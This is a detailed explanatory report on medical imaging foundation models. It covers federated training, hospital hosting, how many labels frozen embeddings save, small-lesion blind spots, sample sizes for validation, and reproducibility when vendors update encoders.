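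Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. Microsoft trained MedImageInsight in five days on 64 V100s, or 7,680 GPU-hours. At $3.12 an hour, the price Kiraly and colleagues paid for a machine with one V100, that would cost about $24,000. The estimate leaves out failed experiments and staff, and Microsoft started from an existing vision model. TANGERINE, a chest CT model in the review by Vergara-Richart and colleagues, was trained on 98,588 scans with four A6000 workstation GPUs. Of the 67 teams in the review, 21 used a single GPU.

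Data are a bigger problem, because few hospitals have an archive like Michigan's, which covers three decades. Even that archive has few cases of rare diseases. If a condition appeared in one of every 50,000 studies, Michigan would have about 19 cases, and most hospitals would have one or none.

### Training across several hospitals

Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together without pooling their images. A central server sends the current weights to every hospital. Each one trains the model for a while on its own images and sends the changed weights back. The server then combines them, most simply by taking an average:

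w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from hospital k, nₖ is the number of images that hospital trained on, and n is the total across all hospitals. The server sends out the new w and the next round begins. Ten archives of Michigan's size would have about 190 cases of the rare condition, and no image would need to leave its hospital.

The average gives more weight to hospitals with more images. If one hospital has 90,000 images and another has 10,000, the smaller one contributes only a tenth of the average, and the shared model may fit its scanners poorly. The smaller hospital can make up for some of this by training its own classifier head.

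One of the models in the review, UltraFedFM, was trained this way. Its developers used 1,015,754 ultrasound images, built versions with up to 632 million parameters and tested the model on at least ten tasks. The tests included data from other centres. Joint training gives the participants more control, but other hospitals can't run UltraFedFM because its developers didn't release the weights or the code.

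### What the hospital has to look after

A hospital that hosts its own model has to keep the server running and patched, and also has to detect drops in accuracy. Microsoft says users of its open models have to build their own monitoring for this. Google no longer offers a hosted trial, so a hospital has to deploy a model before it can find out whether it is useful. If something breaks, the hospital can post a question on a public forum that Google staffs. Google says a managed service is often cheaper for large language models once engineering and maintenance are counted, which is consistent with the earlier comparison for report drafting.

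The hardware can be modest. The smaller version of MedGemma has 4 billion parameters and needs 6.4 GB of memory at 16-bit precision, so it fits on one Nvidia L4, a GPU with 24 GB. MedImageInsight's image encoder is about a tenth the size of that model. Google suggests running models on ordinary processors when the results can wait.

Fine-tuning on a small local dataset can also make a model worse at things it used to do well, which de Almeida and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. The simplest way to avoid this is to freeze the encoder and train only a head, which Google also recommends trying first.

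Hospitals can share much of the installation work. *MHub.ai* (Nürnberg, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) describes a free platform that packages published imaging models in containers. Each container holds a model's weights, code and software libraries. It accepts DICOM files directly, and users start every model with the same kind of command. Of the platform's 30 models so far, 20 couldn't read DICOM in their original form and nine came with no documentation.

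Every container also comes with a public sample image and the output the model should produce from it. A built-in program runs the model on the sample, compares the result with the expected output and lists any differences. The MHub.ai team repeats this test whenever it updates the shared software and doesn't publish a container that fails. A hospital can run the same test after installation to check that the model works on its own machine.

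Nürnberg and colleagues used the system to run three lung segmentation models from different developers on 422 public chest CT scans, without converting any files. They compared the results with experts' outlines for the 303 scans that had them. All three models did well, although one was slightly less accurate on the left lung. A hospital could use the same method to choose between models on its own patients' scans, which is more informative than comparing figures from different papers.

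A hospital that uses MHub.ai still needs technical staff. MHub.ai runs on Docker, which may require administrator rights that some hospitals won't grant, and many of the models need a GPU. The containers don't include GPU drivers, so the hospital has to install and patch those along with the rest of the server. A test on one sample image can't catch every fault. The published commands fetch the container currently labelled "latest", so a hospital that wants a fixed model should store the version it validated. Most of the models outline organs and tumours. Only two extract features for use by other models, so a clinic that wants embeddings will often have to package an encoder itself.

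### Who can realistically do this

Device makers are best placed to run downloaded weights because they already employ engineers and need a model that stays the same after a regulator has reviewed it. The termination clause is a risk for them, though, since Google can invoke it because of how a regulator views Google's role, even if the device maker has done nothing wrong.

A research group can run an open encoder with a single rented GPU and one person who can program, because nobody's treatment depends on the server staying up overnight. A university hospital with an imaging informatics team could run the encoder in routine use, provided it pays for monitoring and for someone to be on call.

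Training from scratch makes sense for consortia and for a few large health systems with archives close in size to Michigan's. A smaller hospital could join a network like RACOON and help validate models on its own patients, which takes much less computing power than training. A hospital with no technical staff is better off with a finished medical device or a vendor's endpoint.

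## Do pretrained embeddings reduce the data a clinic needs?

A clinic has to label images to train a classifier head, whether it calls a vendor's endpoint or runs an encoder on its own server. Developers promise that this takes far fewer labeled images than training a whole network. The promise holds up well for findings that change much of the image, but poorly for small ones. The clinic also needs other labeled images to test whether its tool works, and the promise doesn't cover those.

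### Why a small head can learn from few images

A logistic-regression head on MedImageInsight has 1,024 weights and a constant, while DenseNet121, a conventional network that researchers often use for X-rays, has about 8 million parameters. A model with fewer parameters has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in its training set. But parameter count can't be the whole explanation, because a head with 1,024 weights could usually fit 45 images perfectly even with random labels. The explanation also depends on how the encoder arranges the images.

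A simplified model makes this clearer. Suppose the embeddings of healthy and diseased patients form two round clouds in d dimensions. Their centres are Δ apart, measured in standard deviations of the clouds. The clinic labels n images of each kind, and its head scores a new image by its position along the line between the two average embeddings. Then, approximately,

AUC ≈ Φ( (Δ/√2) / √(1 + 2d/(nΔ²)) )

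where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The term 2d/(nΔ²) is the price of having few labels. It shrinks as n grows, and with unlimited labels the AUC reaches Φ(Δ/√2).

If the two clouds of embeddings are a distance Δ = 3 apart, the AUC can't exceed 0.98. When the embeddings vary freely in 1,000 dimensions, 20 images of each kind give an AUC of only 0.73, and the clinic needs about 500 of each to reach 0.96. When they vary in only 20 dimensions, 20 images of each kind give 0.97. Good pretraining helps by moving the clouds apart and by removing variation unrelated to disease. The number of labels needed grows with d/Δ², where d is the number of dimensions, so an encoder that doubles the distance between the clouds cuts the number of labels needed to a quarter.

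The same formula gives an AUC of 0.5 when Δ is zero, however many images the clinic labels. If the encoder gives the same embedding to an X-ray with a tiny nodule and one without, every head must give them the same score. Andrew Sellergren, a Google engineer who worked on CXR Foundation, acknowledged "some loss of information" in RSNA's *Advanced AI Expands Possibilities of Chest X-Ray Classification*. He hoped the embedding would keep what matters for diagnosis, much as a radiology report does. A network trained on the pixels can still learn to use details the embedding has lost.

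### Tuberculosis from 45 X-rays

The best-known evidence that pretrained embeddings reduce the data a clinic needs comes from a Google paper, *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest X-ray Models using Less Data*. Chen, Nabulsi and colleagues (2022) took networks pretrained on everyday photographs and trained them further on the chest X-rays used for the first CXR Foundation model. Software had extracted the normal and abnormal labels from radiology reports, so nobody had to label these X-rays by hand. They compared this approach with ordinary transfer learning, in which a network pretrained on photographs is trained directly on the clinical task.

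The team tried both approaches on ten tasks, including fractures, airspace opacity and tuberculosis. The five datasets contained 684,955 X-rays from India, the United States and China, and the training sets ranged from 8 to 32,768 images. For each task the team trained a linear head, a small neural network on the embeddings, and a fully fine-tuned network. On most tasks the chest X-ray encoder needed fewer labels to reach the same AUC, and in the best case it needed 688 times fewer.

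A small neural network trained on 45 images detected laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis with an AUC of 0.95 on X-rays from an outside source. Its performance was statistically no worse than that of radiologists. Another small network, trained on 528 images, predicted which COVID-19 patients would have severe outcomes, with an AUC of 0.75. Uddin and Sellergren report that small networks on frozen embeddings did better on both tasks than a network fine-tuned on the entire dataset.

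The tuberculosis result is impressive, particularly because the test images came from elsewhere, but it is probably close to the best case. Tuberculosis often changes large areas of the lung. Google had also trained the encoder to separate normal X-rays from abnormal ones, which is most of what detecting tuberculosis requires if the patients without it are healthy. The 688-fold figure is also a maximum, measured against an encoder that had not been trained on medical images. A clinic choosing between two medical encoders today shouldn't expect a difference anywhere near that large. Mozziyar Etemadi, a co-author at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, told RSNA that the results were not directly clinically applicable.

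Google's later models showed the same pattern. Kiraly and colleagues trained linear heads for several findings in two public datasets. With the same number of training images, heads on newer versions of CXR Foundation performed better on average than heads on the original. In all 11 pathology tasks they tried, heads on Path Foundation did better than heads on an encoder trained on photographs, and reached an AUC above 0.8 in ten of them.

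### CT Foundation's seven tasks

Google tested CT Foundation on seven tasks. Six were clinical and covered bleeding inside the skull, calcium deposits in the chest and heart, lung cancer, suspicious lesions in the abdomen, kidney stones and abdominal aortic aneurysm. The seventh, an administrative task, was to sort scans into eight types, such as spine or extremities, which could help route them.

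Kiraly and Traverse trained small neural networks on increasing numbers of scans and tested all the networks for each task on the same test set. Even with limited training data, the networks reached an AUC above 0.8 on all but one of the harder tasks. The lung cancer labels were diagnoses that pathologists had confirmed within two years of the screening scan, and radiologists labelled the brain bleeds.

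For the other four clinical tasks, software extracted the labels from radiology reports. This somewhat favoured the encoder, which had learned to match scans to reports. A head scored well by predicting what the radiologist wrote, even when the radiologist had missed a finding. A hospital that trusts its reports enough to use them this way can also get thousands of training labels without asking a doctor to label any scans, so it has less need to get by with few labels.

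The seven tasks show that small heads can work on CT Foundation's embeddings. They don't measure how many labels the embeddings save, because Google had no comparable encoder to test alongside CT Foundation.

### What happens with several thousand labels

Li, Merkow and colleagues (2025), in *From Embeddings to Accuracy*, tested seven encoders on 8,842 X-rays from 7,045 patients. Each image had one of seven labels: a normal study, one of three kinds of tube or line, a rib fracture, or air in the chest cavity or abdomen. The figure of 0.931 for the open MedImageInsight, which performed best, comes from this study. Several of its authors work for Microsoft, which owns MedImageInsight.

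| Model | How the team used it | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MedImageInsight (Microsoft) | Frozen, with a head | 93.1% |
| MedSigLIP (Google) | Frozen, with a head | 91.0% |
| Rad-DINO (Microsoft) | Frozen, with a head | 90.7% |
| CXR Foundation (Google) | Frozen, with a head | 88.6% |
| DenseNet121 | Fine-tuned from photographs | 87.2% |
| BiomedCLIP (Microsoft) | Frozen, with a head | 82.8% |
| DenseNet121 | Frozen, with a head | 81.1% |
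| Med-Flamingo | Frozen, with a head | 78.5% |

The team split the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn, training each time on about 64% of the images, or some 5,700. The study is therefore good evidence that the embeddings hold useful information, but it can't show how well a clinic would do with 50 labels.

MedImageInsight's lead over the fine-tuned DenseNet121 is nearly six points, but the DenseNet's score varied by five to six points between the five rounds, while the scores of heads on the better encoders varied by less than one. CXR Foundation's lead of 1.4 points over the DenseNet is therefore too small to mean much. CXR Foundation may also have been at a disadvantage, because the team used 1,024 numbers per image, many fewer than it normally returns. DenseNet121 is an old, small network, and a stronger conventional model might have closed some of the gap.

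Pretrained embeddings clearly reduce computing time. Fine-tuning the DenseNet took about seven and a half hours on a GPU. Once the embeddings had been computed, training a logistic-regression head took three seconds on an ordinary processor. With MedImageInsight embeddings, that head scored 93.0%, almost the same as the best head.

The best head had an AUC of 91.2% for breathing tubes but correctly classified only 19.1% of the images with that label. It classified more than half of them as feeding tubes. Patients with a breathing tube often have a feeding tube as well, and the study allowed only one label per image, so part of this error may come from the labelling. Li and colleagues suspect that the encoder blurs fine detail when it condenses the image into a single embedding. They had 521 breathing-tube images, so a shortage of examples is a less likely cause.

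### Frozen encoders against fine-tuned ones

In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) at Emory University compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same models. They tested six medical encoders, two general-purpose ones, and SegFormer, a network they trained from scratch. They used 4,758 X-rays for pneumothorax and 5,000 for an enlarged heart, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases.

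| Model | Pneumothorax, frozen | Pneumothorax, fine-tuned | Enlarged heart, frozen | Enlarged heart, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ (medical) | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.939 | 0.940 |
| MedImageInsight (medical) | 0.958 | 0.959 | 0.945 | 0.937 |
| BiomedCLIP (medical) | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.892 | 0.908 |
| SigLIP2 (general-purpose) | 0.871 | 0.895 | 0.866 | 0.919 |
| DINOv2 (general-purpose) | 0.870 | 0.869 | 0.842 | 0.872 |

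Fine-tuning barely improved the best medical encoders, and it made MedImageInsight slightly worse at recognising an enlarged heart. SegFormer scored 0.887 for pneumothorax, well below a simple head on Ark+ or MedImageInsight, although the difference in the comparison using frozen encoders was not statistically significant with only five rounds of testing. A clinic with a few thousand labels and a similar task loses little performance by leaving a good encoder frozen.

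Other teams have found the opposite. *MedImageInsight for Thoracic Cavity Health Classification from Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned MedImageInsight was better at separating normal X-rays from abnormal ones than classifier heads trained on the model's frozen embeddings. The fine-tuned model did better on every measure, including calibration (how well the scores match patients' actual chances of disease). Glocker's bias study likewise found that a conventional model beat classifier heads trained on frozen CXR Foundation embeddings.

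Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues reviewed 705 studies in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) and found no consistent ranking of frozen, partly updated and fully updated models. The order changed with the task, the amount of data and the comparator. A clinic therefore can't tell from the literature which approach will work best for it, but it can train a head on frozen embeddings in an afternoon and use the result as a baseline for fine-tuning.

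### General-purpose encoders

A clinic could also use a free encoder trained on ordinary photographs, without involving a medical vendor. The Emory results suggest that this would be less accurate, since both general-purpose encoders scored about nine points below the best medical ones for pneumothorax when frozen.

However, medical encoders do not always perform much better than general-purpose ones. BiomedCLIP, which Microsoft trained on figures from scientific articles, barely beat the general-purpose encoders at detecting pneumothorax. In the Wisconsin comparison, Med-Flamingo, which was trained on medical textbooks and articles, did worse than a frozen DenseNet121 trained only on photographs. Published figures often show classic examples of a disease, while hospital X-rays are messier. Encoders trained on large numbers of real clinical images did much better in both studies.

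Wu and Papież (2025), in *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification through a Benchmark Study*, tested 12 general-purpose models on 12 sets of small medical images. Fine-tuning the encoder gave better results than freezing it in almost every test. On photographs of skin lesions, it raised DINOv2's accuracy from 84% to 92%. With 20 to 600 training images per class, accuracy kept rising steeply as they added images, and they concluded that learning from a few examples was still difficult. Google's result with 45 X-rays was therefore due in good part to an encoder already trained on chest X-rays.

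Wu and Papież also compared general-purpose models with published results for three medically pretrained models, and the general-purpose models mostly performed better. This is weak evidence against medical pretraining, because another team had trained the medical models and there were no results for them with frozen encoders.

Wu and Papież fine-tuned a general-purpose model on breast ultrasound images and reached an accuracy of 92%. An earlier group had reached 84% with the same model and images, and the difference came mostly from the choice of learning rates. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore make a frozen encoder look better than it is, and vendors have little reason to tune the models they compare against their own. A clinic should ask how carefully the baseline was tuned before it believes a claimed reduction in the data it needs.

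### Predicting the spread of cancer from CT embeddings

The encoder can also save another kind of labour. In *Comparing the Performance of Foundation Model Derived Embeddings with Traditional Approaches*, Schmitz, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Google's CT Foundation API to predict which patients with head and neck cancer would develop distant metastases within two years. They had scans of 2,327 patients from a Toronto hospital and kept 508 patients for testing, 84 of whom had metastases.

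The usual method for this task is radiomics. An expert has to outline the tumour on the scan, and software then calculates hundreds of measurements of its shape and texture. CT Foundation works without an outline, although the team used the tumour's location to trim the scans before uploading them.

| Information the model used, besides clinical data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Radiomics and a purpose-trained network | 0.794 |
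| CT Foundation embeddings | 0.791 |
| Radiomics | 0.772 |
| A purpose-trained network | 0.753 |
| Nothing | 0.771 |

None of the differences between the imaging models and CT Foundation remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The model in the last row used a different type of classifier and only clinical facts, such as age, smoking and tumour stage. CT Foundation improved on it by just 0.02. With another type of classifier, radiomics did as well as the embeddings. The scans seem to add little here, whatever method extracts the information.

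All the models trained on the same 1,819 patients, so the study doesn't show that CT Foundation needs fewer of them. It did remove the need for outlining, which takes an expert's time for each patient, and that is a real gain for a research group with no radiation oncologist available to do it. It also reduced the computing, since the number of parameters to train fell from 97 million to about 2,600 by Schmitz and colleagues' count.

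### Small lesions

The most serious limit of frozen embeddings is that they can obscure small findings. Many encoders divide an image into patches, compute a list of numbers for each patch and then condense the lists into one. If Rad-DINO, which uses 37 by 37 patches, simply averaged its 1,369 lists, a lesion in one patch would change the result by only 1/1,369 as much as it changed that patch's list. Real encoders often use a learned weighting instead of a plain average, but they have the same problem.

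*Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) measured the loss by artificially changing X-rays from three collections totaling 492,724 images. Linear heads using the condensed embedding could not detect changes covering less than about 0.1% of the image. The information was still in the patches. Heads using the relevant patches had AUCs 0.41 to 0.49 higher than heads using the condensed embedding, close to the 0.5 difference between chance and perfect performance.

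On a chest X-ray covering about 40 by 40 centimetres, 0.1% of the area is 1.6 square centimetres, the size of a round nodule 1.4 centimetres across, which can be an early cancer. A more complex head might recover a little of what linear heads missed, but it can't restore information the encoder has dropped.

CT embeddings have the same weakness. *Big, Bright, or Invisible* (2026) tested frozen 3D encoders on a wide range of incidental findings, abnormalities the doctor wasn't looking for. Classifiers trained on their embeddings scored 0.05 for faint, hazy ground-glass nodules and 0.02 for partly solid ones, on a skill score where values near zero mean chance performance. The labels may be part of the problem, since software extracted them from reports and its errors affected the rarest findings most.

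Li and colleagues at Emory found a related failure that an overall AUC would have hidden. Doctors treat a large or worrying pneumothorax by putting a tube into the chest. In their data, 77% of the patients with the smallest pneumothoraces had a tube, compared with 11% of the people with no pneumothorax. When a tube was visible, the head on MedImageInsight detected 97% of the small cases. When there was no tube, no frozen encoder did better than guessing. The heads had learned to recognise the treatment, which makes them unreliable for untreated patients, who most need a warning.

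Fine-tuning only partly helped. Afterward, MedImageInsight caught 72% of the small cases without a tube. More labels of the same kind wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the tube would have predicted the diagnosis just as well in a larger sample. The clinic would have to deliberately collect untreated cases.

Access to the embedding of each image patch helps with some of these tasks. A clinic has that access if it holds the model's weights, but not if its endpoint returns only one condensed embedding. Even patch embeddings aren't always enough. When the Emory team trained heads on patch embeddings from frozen encoders to outline a pneumothorax, the best scored only 0.43 for overlap with the correct outline, where 1 is perfect, while SegFormer, trained from scratch, scored 0.48. For the heart, which is large and has a clear edge, frozen encoders scored 0.89 to 0.94.

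### Labels for testing

A clinic can train a head on 45 images, but it can't test one on 45 images. Suppose it wants to know the tool's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the tool flags. If the true value is p and the clinic accepts a margin of error m, then for 95% confidence it needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

patients who have the disease. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 139. If 5% of patients have the disease, the clinic has to collect and label about 2,780 images to find 139 of them.

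| Margin of error | Diseased patients needed | Images at 5% prevalence | Images at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 700 | 3,500 |
| 5 points | 139 | 2,780 | 13,900 |
| 3 points | 385 | 7,700 | 38,500 |

This formula doesn't include the encoder, so estimating sensitivity to a given precision takes as many test images with a good encoder as with a poor one, unless sensitivity is close to 100%.

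Counting test images makes the overall saving much smaller. With a 688-fold saving in training data, a clinic would train on 45 images instead of 30,960. Adding 2,780 test images in both cases brings the totals to 2,825 and 33,740, a 12-fold saving. A less effective encoder might let the clinic train on 500 images instead of 4,000. With the same test set, it would label 3,280 images instead of 6,780, or about half as many.

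Measuring a model's sensitivity in a subgroup requires enough diseased patients from that subgroup. To measure it separately for men and women, each to within 5 points, the clinic needs 278 cases, or about 5,560 images. For a minority that makes up 10% of its patients, it would need about 27,800 images to find 139 cases, if the disease is equally common in that group. The cancer study's test set had 88 women, and only about 15 of them had a metastasis if metastases were as common among them as among all the patients. With 15 cases, the margin of error on a sensitivity near 70% is 23 points.

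Clinics can reduce the work by searching old reports for the disease. If a search finds 139 positive cases and the clinic adds 139 negative ones, it has to check only 278 images. Li and colleagues at Wisconsin found their cases with a keyword search, then had a radiologist and a medical physicist review the reports. But a search finds only the cases that a radiologist noticed and wrote down. Those are likely to be easier than the ones radiologists miss, so the measured sensitivity will probably be too high. A careful clinic would use these cases for a first check, then test the tool on consecutive patients before relying on it.

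For rare diseases, testing a model is harder than training it. If the encoder separates a rare condition well, 20 cases might be enough to train a head. But for the condition that appears in one of every 50,000 studies, finding 139 test cases would take nearly seven million studies. Michigan's 19 or so cases would give a margin of error of 13 points even if the team used them all for testing. Hospitals would have to pool their test cases, whichever encoder they used.

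The tool also has to be tested again at each new site, because a shortcut that worked at the first hospital may fail at the second. Buyers can learn little about this from most published work. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm independent external validation in only 173 of the 705 studies, and just ten reported anything on calibration or uncertainty. Google's own researchers tell users to validate each application on data from the patients it will serve. A clinic also needs some local images to set the decision threshold, and these have to be separate from the test images, or the test will overstate the tool's performance.

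### Where the saving is large

Embeddings reduce data needs most when a clinic has fewer than a few hundred training labels and the finding alters much of the image. Research groups checking whether an idea is worth pursuing benefit most, because they can accept a wide margin of error and postpone the full test until the idea looks promising.

The advantage of pretrained embeddings shrinks as labels accumulate, but the point at which conventional models catch up varies. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) compared models on small image patches of single cells. Foundation models beat every network trained from scratch when training labels were capped at 512 or fewer. Several conventional networks roughly matched frozen encoders at caps of about 2,000 to 4,000, and one custom network overtook the foundation models. At Emory, frozen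 encoders were still ahead at about 3,000 training images. A hospital that already has several thousand good labels should also train a conventional model and compare the two on the same test set.

It doesn't have to guess how many labels it will need. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, fitted power-law curves to the accuracy of chest X-ray classifiers as the training set grew. A typical curve of this kind is

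AUC(n) = a − b × n^(−c)

where a is the level at which accuracy flattens out, and b and c describe how fast it gets there. If c is 0.5, for instance, four times as many labels halve the remaining gap. They found that curves from just 50 labelled cases predicted the final plateau accurately, and that two chest X-ray foundation models needed far fewer labels than a conventional ResNet-50.

A clinic can therefore label 50 cases, fit the curve and check its plateau, a. If the plateau is high enough, the clinic can work out how many more training labels to buy and spend the rest of its budget on testing. If it is too low, more labels won't help much, and the clinic should try another encoder, fine-tune this one or train a model on the pixels. The curve depends on which cases are labeled, so a clinic looking for small, untreated pneumothoraces should make sure its 50 include some.

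Test labels will account for most of the cost for a device maker that needs narrow margins of error across sexes, age groups and several hospitals. The pretrained encoder will still save weeks of engineering, but it will barely reduce the number of patients the company has to find.

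## Can a result be reproduced when the vendor controls the model?

For a clinical user, reproducibility can mean any of three things: the same image gives the same embedding over time, another team can rerun a published study, or a tool keeps the performance the hospital measured during validation. Users can keep embeddings the same if they hold the model's weights and software. A vendor's endpoint doesn't give them that control, which makes it harder to rerun a study or rely on an old validation.

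| Demand | What has to stay fixed | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The same image gives the same embedding tomorrow | Encoder weights, preprocessing, numerical precision | A model identifier that changes whenever any of these change |
| Another team can rerun a published study | The same, plus the head, the threshold and the split of patients into training and test sets | Access to the encoder or to saved embeddings, and to the labels and code |
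| A validated tool keeps its measured performance | The encoder settings, the head and the threshold | Repeated testing, because patients and scanners change |

A stable embedding doesn't guarantee stable performance. A hospital can run the same encoder for five years and still see its tool get worse after it buys a new scanner. And when a vendor replaces the encoder and every embedding changes, the hospital can sometimes get its old accuracy back by retraining the head.

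### Weights, preprocessing and rounding

Preprocessing can change an embedding even if the weights stay the same, and for at least one encoder the effect is large. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran 18 public encoders on their own computers and recorded the exact revision of nearly all of them. They later embedded 5,000 chest X-rays again, replacing each encoder's own preprocessing with one shared routine. Agreement on which X-rays were similar barely changed for most pairs of encoders, but it fell by 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1 for pairs that included MedGemma's encoder. That is a large drop, because typical agreement between two encoders is only about 0.09.

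Rounding has a smaller effect. The team ran most of the encoders with 16-bit numbers, which hold about three significant digits, and switched to another format if an encoder's output overflowed. A vendor might make a similar switch to save money. The AUC would hardly change, but if the hospital flags totals above 1.5, a patient whose total was 1.499 could be flagged after the switch.

A version number may not be enough to identify a model. The catalogue history of the open MedImageInsight model starts with version 1 on 3 August 2026, almost two years after the model's release, because Microsoft moved it to a new publishing system that day. Someone who used the model in 2025 has to identify the weights another way, such as with a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file does. Users of a vendor-hosted model can't compute a checksum because they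 don't have the file.

Running a model in the cloud doesn't prevent anyone from reproducing a study. In *End-to-end reproducible AI pipelines in radiology using the cloud*, Bontempi, Nuernberg and colleagues (2024) reran two published lung cancer studies on rented Google machines, using open weights and public scans. In one, the original model had an AUC of 0.70 on 206 patients, and the rerun gave 0.68. The difference was not statistically significant, and the tumour outlines had been revised in the meantime. The other study had trained a linear model on a foundation model's embeddings, and the rerun also reproduced its results.

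Bontempi and colleagues came from the group that developed both models, and they considered their detailed knowledge of the models necessary. In the study with 206 patients, the published code left out the preprocessing, so outsiders would have had to guess at it. With a closed endpoint, outsiders couldn't have run the original encoder at all once the vendor changed it.

### Why a better encoder can break a working tool

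Suppose an encoder returns a vector z of only two numbers per image, (2, 0) for every diseased patient and (−2, 0) for every healthy one. The hospital's classification head has weights w = (1, 0) and no constant term, so the score w·z is 2 for diseased patients and −2 for healthy ones, which gives an AUC of 1.0.

The vendor now releases a new encoder that turns the whole space by 90 degrees. Diseased patients land at (0, 2) and healthy ones at (0, −2). The two groups are as far apart as before, so the new embeddings contain all the information the old ones did. But the old head ignores the second number, where all of that information now is:

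w·z = 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0

Every patient gets a total of 0, so the AUC falls to 0.5. The tool would be useless even if the new encoder were better than the old one in every other respect.

A smaller turn can cause errors that the AUC doesn't show. After a turn of 60 degrees, the totals are 1 and −1, so the ranking is still perfect and the AUC stays at 1.0, but a hospital that flags totals above 1.5 would flag nobody.

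Little in training fixes the orientation of an encoder's embeddings. Contrastive training depends only on the similarities between embeddings, and rotation doesn't change those. In 1,024 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.03, so a head moved to an unrelated encoder captures almost none of what it was trained to detect. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried this with every pair of encoders whose embeddings had the same length, and the old heads had a mean AUC of 0.506. If a vendor instead continued training from its current weights, the disruption would probably be smaller, but the customer couldn't know how much smaller without testing.

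In the example, refitting the head to w = (0, 1) brings the AUC back to 1.0. But the refitted head is a new model that may misclassify different patients, so the hospital has to validate it again, and a device maker may also have to satisfy a regulator.

Retesting is cheap if the hospital kept its test images, because their labels describe the patients and don't depend on the encoder. Embedding the 2,780 images from the earlier example would cost $1.87 at Premium's list price. To refit the head, the hospital needs images that aren't in the test set. It also needs some newer test images if its patients or scanners have changed.

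### How much medical encoders agree

Switching between encoders would be easy if they differed only by a rotation. In a July 2026 study, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured how similar 18 public encoders are, using 755,207 images from 14 datasets. The encoders had between 7 million and 1.1 billion parameters, and the images were chest X-rays, pathology patches, skin photographs, retinal photographs and mammograms.

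Their measure of agreement compares each image's nearest neighbours:

m = (1/N) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Here Aᵢ is the set of k images closest to image i according to one encoder, Bᵢ is the same set according to the other, and N is the number of images. If two encoders differ only by a rotation, m is 1. With 2,500 images and k = 10, m would be 0.004 if both sets of neighbours were random.

On chest X-rays, two public encoders shared on average fewer than one neighbour in ten (m = 0.091). A network with random weights reached an m of 0.036 with them. Agreement was highest on pathology patches, at 0.300. The encoders therefore differ by much more than a rotation.

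To find out why, the team trained 101 more models, changing one factor at a time. In the main experiment, they trained small models from the same starting weights on the same 121,135 chest X-rays. For each training method, they compared models that differed only in the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as image order.

| What the model learned to do | Agreement between two seeds |
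|---|---|
| Predict labels for 13 findings | 0.062 |
| Fill in hidden parts of the image | 0.411 |
| Match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself | 0.571 |
| Recognise two altered views of one image | 0.606 |
| Match X-rays to their reports | 0.653 |

Label training also gave the lowest agreement in the other four settings, which included pathology and larger models, though in one of them the differences were too small to pass the team's preset test. This is probably because predicting 13 labels determines only the few directions that separate those findings and leaves everything else to chance.

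A vendor can therefore keep its encoder more similar between versions by its choice of training method, and keeping the same seed may also help. Models trained to recognise altered views agreed at 0.780 when they had the same seed but no patients in common, compared with 0.594 for models trained on the same patients with different seeds. This comparison used only two pairs of each kind and needs repeating, but it suggests that a vendor could add new patients to its training data without greatly changing the existing nearest neighbours.

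RAD-DINO, BiomedCLIP and TorchXRayVision were among the four most accurate encoders on chest X-rays, but they were also among the four that agreed least with the others. High agreement with other encoders is therefore not a sign of accuracy, or a good reason for a hospital to choose an encoder.

### Carrying an old head over to a new encoder

Low agreement seems to rule out any simple translation between encoders, but the same team found that one works well. They fitted a linear mapping from the new embedding to the old one:

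z_old ≈ A z_new + c

The computer chooses the matrix A and the constants c that minimize the squared error over a set of images that both encoders have embedded. These images don't need labels. The old head then scores new patients from the translated embedding.

The team tested 306 ordered pairs of encoders on 14 chest findings. With 2,048 X-rays to fit the mapping, the transferred heads kept 93.7% of their original AUC on average. With 4,096 they kept 98.7%, and with 8,192 there was no average loss. A head for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) went from an AUC of 0.886 on RAD-DINO to 0.894 on MedGemma's encoder. At Premium's price, embedding 8,192 X-rays costs about $5.50.

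Fitting the mapping takes many images because it has many unknowns. If the new encoder returns 1,024 numbers, the mapping has 1,025 unknowns for each number in the old embedding, so 2,048 images supply only about two equations per unknown. A new encoder with a longer embedding would need more images.

The mapping can succeed where the neighbours disagree because a head uses only one direction in the embedding. Putting the mapping into the head's formula gives

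w·(A z_new + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·z_new + (w·c + b)

which is just another linear head on the new embedding. With ordinary least squares, it is the same head the hospital would get by training a new one to imitate the old one's totals. The hospital therefore doesn't even need the old embeddings. Saved totals for several thousand images are enough, provided it still has the images.

A new head trained to imitate the old one also copies its faults. If the old head learned to recognise chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs, the new one will too. Least squares also pulls extreme totals towards the average, so a threshold of 1.5 may flag fewer patients than before even when the AUC is unchanged. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured AUC but not performance at a fixed threshold, where a clinic would notice a change. A hospital should set the threshold again and retest.

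On a separate German collection of 50,000 X-rays, transferred heads were slightly better than the originals at detecting findings and grading their severity. They were slightly worse at distinguishing left from right, where the mean AUC fell from 0.730 to 0.705. The team tested transfer only on chest X-rays, so it is unclear whether CT or pathology heads would transfer as well.

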